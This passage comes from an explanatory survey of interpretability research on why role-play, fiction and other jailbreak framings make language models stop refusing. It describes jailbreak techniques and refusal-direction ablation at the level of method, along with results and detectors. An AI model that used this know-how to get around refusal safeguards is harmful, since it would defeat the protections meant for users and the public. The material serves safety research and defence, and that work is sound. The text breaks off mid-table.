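# Whether language models internally register harm when a request is framed as fiction, role-play or a hypothetical

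## How a model comes to refuse, and what it means for harm to register

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Later training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and teaches it to refuse requests for help with dangerous or criminal acts. But a model that refuses a harmful request stated plainly will sometimes answer it when a user sets it in a story, gives the model a role to play or calls the case hypothetical. A framing is text that a user places around a request in this way, or a rewriting that changes how the request is presented but not what it asks for. A refusal reversal occurs when a model refuses the plain request but does not refuse the framed one.

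Role-play can greatly reduce refusals. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) gave four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters harmful requests from two standard test sets, once plainly and once inside each of four role-play texts. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, but only between 0% and 10.4% under role-play, averaged over the four texts. Some of that drop may have another cause, because for three of the models the plain version also included a one-line general system message that the role-play version lacked. The fourth model, Gemma, had no such message in either version, and its refusals also fell sharply.

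It is odd that framing a request as fiction, role-play or a hypothetical can get a model to comply, because the words that led it to refuse a moment ago are still in the input. The framing may stop the model's internal processing from marking the request as harmful. Alternatively, the mark may still be there but no longer lead to a refusal, or it may appear only once the answer is under way. The model's output looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have examined its internal processing.

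A model that stops refusing may still not deliver the original harm. *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to write fallacious arguments, compared seven framings across 80 claims. Average refusal rates differed sharply between framings but ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3% between claims. Refusals dropped steeply under an educational framing, but the answers also changed, mostly into labelled demonstrations of a fallacy for teaching. Because the framings differed in role, output format and stated intent, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

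### Tokens, layers and the chat format

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. The first token or two usually show whether the model will refuse, and every later token depends partly on what the model has already written.

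A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, with thousands of entries in a mid-sized model. Each layer adds to this list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. If the activations over the words of a request carry information about harm, attention has to move that information forward before it can affect how the answer starts.

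Chat models also need to distinguish the user's words from their own, so formatting tokens mark where the user's message begins and ends. The assistant-start tokens follow the user's message and are the last input the model processes before it writes its answer. Because these tokens are identical for every request, any difference in their activations must come from the text before them, which makes them a good place to look for the decision to refuse.

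### Instruments for reading and editing activations

The simplest instrument is a difference of averages. A researcher runs a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones through the model, records the activations $h(x)$ at one layer and position, averages each set and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The result is a direction $r$ in activation space. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto $r$ gives a single number, which is higher when the prompt resembles the harmful set. But $r$ captures everything that differs between the two sets, so if the harmful requests mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, $r$ partly reflects topic. For this reason, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a benign twin for each harmful request, with the same topic and form but no harmful aim.

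A probe serves a similar purpose. It is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from activations. A harm signal is any internal measurement that separates harmful from benign requests or text, whatever method produces it. The term does not imply that the model has moral understanding.

Directions and probes can find only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its own categories. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), it expands an activation $\mathbf{h}$ of $d$ numbers into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, then tries to rebuild the original:

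$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training pushes nearly all the entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero on any given token. Each entry is called a feature and tends to become active on one kind of content, often a recognisable subject. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

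A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation rather than a state. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they substituted it for the MLPs of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy predictions. Such a replacement is useful, but it misses a lot.

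From these features Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Adding up all the influences that arrive at $t$ gives its total input. Some are negative, and an active feature that pushes another's activation down is a suppressor. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

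Two gaps in these graphs bear directly on framing. Error nodes stand in for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. A framing might well work by changing those patterns. Each graph also covers only a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a survey of interpretability methods on the website Neuronpedia, describe the graphs as "execution traces", which do not directly reveal a general procedure.

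All of this is observation. To find out what causes what, researchers make an intervention: they edit the activations, leave the prompt alone and see whether the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along it. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one and $\alpha$ for the strength of the edit, the two operations are

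$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Swapping, usually called patching, replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to find where models store facts. They recorded a model's activations on a true statement and a matching false one, then ran the false statement again with a single activation taken from the true run. If the model's verdict flipped from "FALSE" to "TRUE", the activation at that location had contributed to the verdict.

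The best-known result from such edits is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found one in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed a direction for each of 11 groups of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were too vague. The directions differed, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, and the features behind them shared a common core.

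### A refusal traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an ordinary refusal. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using attribution graphs built from a transcoder with 30 million features. The model was asked to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It will advertise either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the combination, which gives off a toxic gas. No single word in the request is alarming, so the refusal depends on inferring the danger from the combination.

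Claude 3.5 Haiku usually opens a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from the token "I". Features for the words "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning" activate features for the danger of mixing them. Those activate a group of harmful-request features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request and help to trigger refusal. Features that respond to the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant also contribute. The harmful-request features then activate features for an assistant declining, which activate features that promote "I" as the opening word. The boundaries between these groups are fuzzy. The assistant and refusal features also suppress features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that later training favoured a stock refusal so strongly that it displaces a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

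They then checked the graph by intervening on the model itself. Suppressing the danger features also reduced the activity of the refusal and warning features, and the model wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because the edit did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own answer. Suppressing the harmful-request features also prevented an immediate refusal, but the model wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement. When they suppressed the features for the human and assistant format, the model opened with a warning, as expected if those features had been inhibiting it. These edits drove the features to negative multiples of their normal activation, further than an ordinary prompt would take them.

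Because one request about cleaning products proves little about refusal in general, the team drew up graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from an existing test set and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to one another. The team then started from a general harmful-request feature and followed connections whose strengths do not depend on any one prompt. These led back to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, and forward to refusal features in deeper layers. The order in the cleaning example, from particular harm to harmful request to refusal, therefore looks like a common route in this model. The influential features also fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no switch.

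Harmful-request features often become active on the line breaks between the user's message and the assistant's label. The general judgement therefore comes after the model has read the whole request and shortly before it starts to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Their method is also better at explaining why a model did something than why it did not, since inactive features do not appear in the graph. It is therefore weakest on the hardest cases, refusal reversals, where the question is why the model did not refuse.

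### What pretraining supplies and later training adds

Features for particular harms are active mostly on the sort of writing found in pretraining data, while the harmful-request features are active mostly in conversations where a human asks an assistant for something improper. Feature dictionaries that Lindsey and colleagues trained on pretraining data alone contained very few refusal features. They take this to suggest that the model learns many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training links them into a general category that triggers refusal. The dictionary result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dictionary built from text with few refusals would find few refusal features in any model.

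Comparisons of models before and after the later training give better support. Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements barely changed, while the refusal direction changed substantially. The finished model's refusal direction worked when transferred to the pretrained model, but transfer the other way had limited effect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through its saved training stages. The study compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions that separate moral from neutral text had a cosine of 0.869 with their fully pretrained form after only 1,000 training steps, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed in place.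 The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. That is about twice the level Reblitz-Richardson set for chance, so the pretrained model already had a precursor of the refusal direction, but a weak one.

Pretrained models do refuse, however. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 post, found that they turned down 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both turned down 3% of harmless ones. In two model families, later training seemed to reinforce an existing refusal mechanism. That mechanism may have come from chatbot conversations in recent pretraining text, which include refusals. In LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, the evidence suggested that later training did not reinforce an existing mechanism. It is still broadly true that models learn about particular harms early and that later training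 makes refusal dependable, but how much of the link between that knowledge and refusal exists before later training varies from model to model.

### Three senses of "register"

Whether harm registers in a model depends on what the word means, and the research uses it, or words like it, in three ways.

In the weakest sense, harm registers if someone can read it out of the activations with a probe or a direction. This is a low bar, because activations can contain information that the model's later computation doesn't use. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson's probe separated moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy at every stage examined, including during pretraining, long before anyone had trained the model to refuse.

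In a stronger sense, a model registers harm only if the information changes its output, which only an intervention can establish. The change need not be a refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the harmful-request features in the cleaning example, the model did not refuse, but its remaining knowledge of the danger led it to write a safety notice instead of an advertisement.

In the strongest sense, the model uses harm as a reason to refuse, meaning only that information about harm affects the decision. An edit that restores a refusal doesn't prove this, because it may have pushed the model towards refusing regardless of harm, as adding the refusal direction does even for harmless requests. A convincing test has to change the information about harm and show that refusal changes as a result. A model can also stop refusing while still being able to judge right and wrong. When Reblitz-Richardson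 removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the model's refusal rate on the test prompts fell from 25% to zero, while its score on moral judgements barely moved (0.73 against 0.75).

For framed requests, the three senses correspond to different failures. The framing might remove the harm signal, or the signal might persist but have no effect on the start of the answer. The signal might also reach the decision but be outweighed by something stronger, such as a suppressor or an instruction to stay in character. Other researchers have found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so measurements can distinguish the first two possibilities.

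### Framed and concealed requests

Requests can be framed in two ways. A wrapper adds text around the original request without changing it, as the role-play texts of Chowdhury and colleagues do. A rewriting paraphrases the request or recasts it completely, often with the help of another language model. Because a wrapper keeps the request's wording, a researcher can compare activations over the same words with and without the framing. A rewriting changes those words, so a weaker harm signal may reflect the new vocabulary as much as the fiction.

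A concealed request differs from a framed one because its harmful content is hidden, for example in the first letters of a string of words, and the model must decode it before it can detect any harm. If no harm signal appears while the model reads such a prompt, the most likely explanation is that the model has not yet decoded it. Lindsey and colleagues traced one hidden-word request in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model spelled out the word without first assembling it internally. A framed request states its harmful content openly, so a missing harm signal there would suggest that the surrounding text had changed how the model processes the harmful words.

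The two are not always easy to separate. If a rewrite replaces every telling word with a vague or euphemistic one, the model still has to do some decoding, even if the result reads as an ordinary story. If the model then recognizes the harm late, the cause could be the fiction or the euphemism, and a test that varies both together cannot separate their effects.

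## Measuring harm and refusal separately before the answer begins

After Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal, researchers often used the same direction to measure harm. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, so a high score seems to indicate that the model treats a prompt as harmful. On that reading, a framing that lowers the score has kept the model from registering the harm.

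But Arditi and colleagues had picked the direction for its effect on refusals, without testing whether it represents harm. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get one candidate direction for each combination of assistant-start token and layer. They then tried the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best produced them when added, while changing little else.

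In one of their examples, adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The edit may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model refuse and then write the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal. The difference matters for framed requests because, if the direction represents only refusal, a low score on it is compatible with an intact harm signal elsewhere in the model.

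### Two positions and four groups of instructions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a representation of harm earlier in the prompt. They had found that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the formatting tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens. So they recorded activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last assistant-start token. The whole instruction is available to the model at both positions, so any difference between them must come from what the model computes as it processes the formatting tokens.

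Ordinary data can't separate harm from refusal, because models mostly refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also collected the exceptions, which were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. All the instructions were plain, with no jailbreaks (changes to a prompt that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse). The refused harmful instructions and the accepted harmless ones each formed a cluster in activation space, and the researchers tested which cluster the exceptions were closer to.

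In one version of the comparison, the measure is a difference of cosines. If $h$ is the activation at one position and layer, and $C_{\text{rh}}$ and $C_{\text{ah}}$ stand for the clusters of refused harmful and accepted harmless instructions, it is

$$\Delta(h) = \cos(h, C_{\text{rh}}) - \cos(h, C_{\text{ah}})$$

averaged over the middle layers. A positive value puts the instruction nearer to the refused harmful cluster. Zhao and colleagues treat the side on which an instruction falls as the model's "belief", about harmfulness at the end of the instruction and about refusal at the last assistant-start token. The word promises rather more than the quantity delivers, since a belief score here is only a relative similarity to two sets of examples.

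At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model went on to accept lay closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it went on to refuse lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the last assistant-start token, the pattern reversed, and instructions grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse them. Zhao and colleagues also tested the remaining formatting tokens and a few tokens before the end of the instruction, but only the instruction's last token grouped both the accepted harmful and the refused harmless instructions by harm in all the models. *HARC* (2026), a later paper on safety training, takes its two prompt directions from the last instruction token and the last assistant-start token, and finds them furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

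This is good evidence against treating the refusal direction as a measure of harm, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the activations at the last assistant-start token might still encode a judgment of harm, but a mistaken one. A model that accepts a harmful instruction may have misjudged it as harmless by that token, which would make its activations resemble those for a harmless instruction. Clustering can't show whether this happened.

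### The reply-inversion test

Steering alone can't separate harm from refusal either. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters of activations at the end of the instruction. When they added it to the activations for harmless instructions, the models refused, just as they do with the refusal direction. Yet the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Telling them apart by steering requires a task in which more harm and more refusal would have opposite effects on the output.

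To solve this, they turned each instruction into a question about whether it could cause harm. The prompt states what the user wants to do and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A harmless instruction therefore calls for "No", the kind of word that usually opens a refusal, while a harmful one calls for the agreeable "Certainly".

The slides by Zhao and colleagues show two cases of the test. In the first, a user wants to make a cake, and the unedited model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". In the second, a user wants to make a bomb, and the unedited model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this answer to "No".

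The last of these results is the strongest evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. When more of that direction is added to a request about a bomb, the model answers that the request could not cause harm. If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The change makes sense only if the direction promotes negative replies whatever the question. Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary instruction but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm, so this direction can't simply be promoting one sort of word. Both responses fit a direction that encodes something like an assessment of harm, which the model then uses as the task requires.

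A reader of the online summary objected to the word "refusal" here. The researchers plotted the share of "No" answers as the refusal rate for this test, but a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The reader argued that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a refusal, which might count against the claim that it controls refusal. The reader accepted that the test still distinguished the two directions.

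One author conceded in reply that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The author explained that the model learns in training to turn requests down with certain words, and that the direction triggers those words, or others similar in meaning, depending on the context. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly". The author expected the model to sometimes decline outright and sometimes still answer something like "No".

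If the refusal score mostly tracks how ready the model is to produce words of refusal, it is less useful as an explanation. A low score on a framed request that the model answered then comes close to describing the same behaviour twice. This problem does not affect the harmfulness direction, so the harm score is more informative.

### Jailbreak prompts and the Latent Guard detector

Zhao and colleagues next scored three kinds of jailbreak prompts. Adversarial suffixes are strings of text that an algorithm optimises to prevent refusal, persuasion recasts the request with arguments for answering it, and prompting templates put set text around the request. The refusal scores were negative overall, as expected for prompts the models answered, but the harmfulness scores were still large for some of the jailbreaks. Those attacks seem to have lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal largely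 unchanged, though other attacks may lower both.

Zhao and colleagues used these measurements to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless by the cluster its activations fall into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time.

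All of these prompts were harmful and all had worked, so the 75% can also measure what persuasion does inside Qwen2. In about three quarters of cases, the activations still fell on the harmful side. In the rest, persuasion may well have removed the harm signal or weakened it enough to move the activations across the boundary. Both kinds of failure therefore seem to occur in one type of attack on one model. The low score for Llama Guard 3 suggests that these rewritings do disguise the harm from a classifier that reads only the text, which makes it more impressive that the harm is still detectable in the target model's own activations so often.

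Latent Guard was particularly good at recognising harmless instructions that a model had wrongly refused, so it does not seem to do well on harmful prompts merely by flagging everything. It also held up when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed the models' behaviour but left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Refusal can evidently disappear while the harm signal remains, whether because of new training or, in some cases, a new prompt.

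### Evidence that jailbreaks lower the harm signal

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery had reached a less reassuring view a year earlier, in June 2024. For the expanded version of their paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), they collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. They concluded that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the harm signal in most of the models they examined.

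To measure harm, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept most of the words and the sentence structure. They took the difference in activations between the two versions at the last token of the instruction, averaged it over all the pairs, and checked how closely the activations for other prompts pointed in the same direction as this average. In Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the similarity rose quickly towards the end of a plain harmful question, but it ended lower for every type of successful jailbreak they plotted. The other models showed the same pattern to different degrees, with a much smaller drop in MPT 7B.

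Bigger drops in the harm signal do not go with more jailbreak success, which suggests that jailbreaks do more than lower that signal. An attack that adds distracting tasks and one that involves poems lowered the signal most, but the poem attack succeeded on only 30% to 52% of questions in the two Vicuna models and Qwen1.5 14B. In that Qwen model, an attack that has the model play an unscrupulous character lowered the signal less but succeeded about 96% of the time.

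Ball and colleagues also edited the model's activations. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between the activations for a request with the jailbreak and for the same request without it. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" while the model was processing successful jailbreaks, mostly of other types. In nearly every case the model went back to refusing. For the 2026 version, they repeated the experiment after removing the part of each vector that lay along the harmfulness direction. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded under each edit, with the effect of a random vector for comparison.

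| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

In Vicuna 13B, the full vector prevented 64 percentage points more jailbreaks than a random one, but removing its harmfulness part reduced that advantage to 18 points. In Qwen1.5 14B the advantage fell from 61 to 32 points, and in MPT 7B it barely changed. Harmfulness therefore accounts for much of the vectors' effect in most models, but almost none in MPT 7B and not all of it in any model. The Llama results are based on only 37 to 50 examples per model. Two of the Llama rows also have the same middle figure and standard deviation, which may be a copying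 error.

Like any edit that restores refusal, this one does not show why the refusal had disappeared. In models other than MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one adds some of that direction. Ball and colleagues had found that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, so refusals could return even if the original jailbreak had worked in some other way.

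### How far the two results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Ball and colleagues measured how far the harm signal falls below its level for the plain request, while Zhao and colleagues asked whether the signal ends up on the harmful or harmless side. A signal can fall a long way and still be on the harmful side. Vicuna may be an example. Ball and colleagues found the largest drops in Vicuna 13B, but they also cite earlier work in which Vicuna could still tell harmful from harmless instructions under two types of jailbreak.

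The token position probably matters as well. Ball and colleagues measured harm at the last token of the instruction, which could mean either the end of the user's text or a formatting token that closes it. If it was a formatting token, Zhao and colleagues' results imply that the measure contains a good deal of refusal, which falls when a jailbreak succeeds. Arditi and colleagues had found the decision to refuse in the tokens that end the instruction, so Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens. The conclusions held, but the drops in measured harm were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This would happen if part of the original drop had been in refusal, but an average over a whole prompt is also a less sensitive measure.

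They validated the direction by showing that it makes models refuse harmless questions. Both of Zhao and colleagues' directions can do that, so this check doesn't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Reply inversion would be a better check, but nobody seems to have applied it to this direction.

Ball and colleagues have the better contrast data. Their harmless questions share most of their wording with the harmful ones, so their direction should depend less on topic. If Zhao and colleagues' clusters partly reflected topic, a jailbreak prompt could keep a high harm score because it still mentions a dangerous subject. Two of Zhao and colleagues' results make that unlikely to be the full explanation. Harmless instructions that models wrongly refuse often contain alarming words, yet these still fell in the harmless cluster. Their harm signal also reversed a model's answer about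 whether making a cake could cause harm, which a pure topic signal would be unlikely to do.

Differences between models are a weak explanation for the two studies' different results, because the studies cover some of the same model families. Zhao and colleagues report on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and Ball and colleagues include Llama 2, Llama 3 and an earlier Qwen. Results do differ between MPT 7B and Vicuna 13B, but both were tested in the same study.

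The attacks also differ between the two studies. Ball and colleagues saw the largest drops in harm score for distracting tasks and poems, neither of which is among the three categories Zhao and colleagues compared. Any measurement at the end of a prompt also has a problem, because a jailbreak that adds text after the harmful request changes the last token. A lower harm score there might mean that the framing has altered how the model processes the request, or only that the prompt now ends on another subject while the harm signal is still present at earlier tokens.

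These results most plausibly mean that jailbreaks often weaken the harm signal at the end of the prompt and less often eliminate it. Ball and colleagues allow for this. They suggest that when the drop is small but the attack succeeds, the model may recognise the harm without this triggering a refusal, or the aim of following instructions may take priority. Zhao and colleagues concluded something similar about the jailbreaks whose harm scores stayed high. The disagreement is mainly about how common each case is, which can't be resolved from these two studies because they use different attacks and measures.

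### Whether one type of attack resembles another

Ball and colleagues found that their vectors worked across jailbreak types, and took this as evidence that diverse jailbreaks share an internal mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, ran the resulting prompts through five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, but they are not harm signals, since all the underlying requests were harmful.

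When the training and test prompts came from the same mixture of attacks, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, left one out of training each time and tested the probe on it. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which they describe as having had no safety fine-tuning. Its probes transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

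A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that success rates varied widely between attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe could therefore do well by detecting which attack a prompt uses and applying that attack's success rate from the training data. This would not help with attacks absent from the training data, so poor transfer of that kind would reveal little about mechanisms.

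However, the probes did pick up something that affects whether models comply. Kirch and colleagues used them to guide edits to the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests. Edits toward compliance nearly doubled the compliance rate, and edits in the other direction reduced it. Nonlinear probes produced larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. Research on directions may therefore miss part of what drives compliance, because it can find only linear features.

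The two results can both be right, because a vector that pushes a model back towards refusal may stop many attacks that got past refusal in different ways. Ball and colleagues demonstrated a shared remedy, which makes a shared cause more plausible. But Kirch and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume a shared cause, and in particular not to assume that findings about suffixes or persuasion also hold for fiction.

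### Which of these attacks are role-play or fiction

Most of the attacks behind these findings are neither role-play nor fiction. The table sorts those that the papers name or describe.

| Study | Role-play or hypothetical | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | None in the analysis of activations | Adversarial suffixes |
| Zhao and colleagues | No separate category; prompting templates are the likeliest place for it | Adversarial suffixes, persuasion |
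| Ball and colleagues | Two unscrupulous characters and a pretended special mode; for the Llama models, a hypothetical scenario combined with other techniques | Distracting tasks, poems, encyclopedia articles, set formats and openings, split-up text, suffixes |
| Kirch and colleagues | One of the same characters and the pretended mode, among 35 methods | Encyclopedia articles, set openings, altered spelling, long series of examples |

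None of the four studies isolates fiction in the ordinary sense of a story that contains the request. The poem attack is literary but doesn't involve role-play, and persuasion provides a pretext that isn't necessarily a story.

The limited evidence on role-play comes mainly from Ball and colleagues. Their three role-play attacks were among the most effective, with success rates between 79% and 98% in the Vicuna models and Qwen1.5 14B. In Vicuna 13B, these attacks lowered the harm measure, as the others did. In Qwen, one of the role-play attacks succeeded with a fairly small drop in that measure. Kirch and colleagues found that a role-play attack was the most successful method in two of their five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, but did not separately describe how role-play affects the activations.

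Even the drop in Vicuna 13B is hard to interpret, because there is no measurement of the same role-play text around a harmless request. A long passage about a character changes the activations whatever the user goes on to ask. If it lowers the harm scores of harmful and harmless requests equally, the model still distinguishes them as well as before. If it lowers only the scores of harmful requests, the framing has made the two harder to distinguish. Chowdhury and colleagues built a benign twin for each harmful request, using the same role-play text, to tell these cases apart.

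## Controlled tests of role-play with matched harmful and benign requests

Chowdhury and colleagues tested how much of the contrast between their paired harmful and benign requests remains under role-play. They ran both requests in each pair on their own and inside the same role-play text, then subtracted the average benign activations from the average harmful ones. This cancelled out anything the role-play text had added equally to both.

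### Models, requests and role-play texts

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, with harmful requests from two public test sets, 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. Each of the four role-play texts gives the model a professional persona, puts the request into a workplace scenario, and ends with a task, some rules and a cue for the answer. The settings are academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study.

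Chowdhury and colleagues divided the requests that a model refused when asked plainly into refusal reversals, which the model no longer refused under role-play, and retained refusals, which it still refused. They used the same role-play texts for both groups, so an internal change that appears equally in both can't explain why refusal disappeared in only one.

Role-play left average refusal rates of at most 10.4%, so the retained groups are small. In the AdvBench requests set aside for one robustness check, the academic setting left two retained refusals in Llama and none in Gemma or Qwen2.5. The historical setting left 49 in Llama, 33 in Gemma and 62 in Qwen2.5. Qwen3 had no retained refusals. The comparison between groups therefore depends heavily on the historical setting and, for Llama and Qwen2.5, on the security exercise.

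### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Both of the main measures use the same formula. At a given layer and place in the prompt, let $r$ be the average difference between harmful and benign requests without role-play, and let $\delta$ be the same difference with role-play. The score is the part of $\delta$ that lies along $r$, as a fraction of the length of $r$:

$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

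(The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 1 means the original contrast keeps its full strength under role-play, 0 means none of it remains, and a negative score means it has reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score harmfulness retention when they compute it from activations averaged over the request's tokens, and refusal transfer when they compute it at the assistant-start tokens. Each score uses its own reference $r$.

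Suppose that activations had only two dimensions. At the request, the plain contrast is $(4, 0)$ and the role-play contrast is $(3, 1)$, so retention is

$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 1 \times 0}{4^2} = \frac{12}{16} = 0.75$$

At the assistant-start tokens, the plain contrast is $(5, 0)$ and the role-play contrast is $(0.5, 1)$, which gives a transfer of $2.5 / 25 = 0.10$. The second component of each role-play contrast doesn't affect the score because it is perpendicular to the reference. The activations for harmful and benign requests may therefore still differ in other directions when the score is low.

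Retention is measured over the words of the request itself, so it avoids the problem that last-token measurements have when a framing adds text after the request.

### The harm signal holds at the request and weakens before the answer

The table gives the scores averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers and over the role-play settings with enough data.

| Model | Refusal under role-play | AdvBench retention | AdvBench transfer | HarmBench retention | HarmBench transfer |
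|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retained | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Retained | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reversed | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
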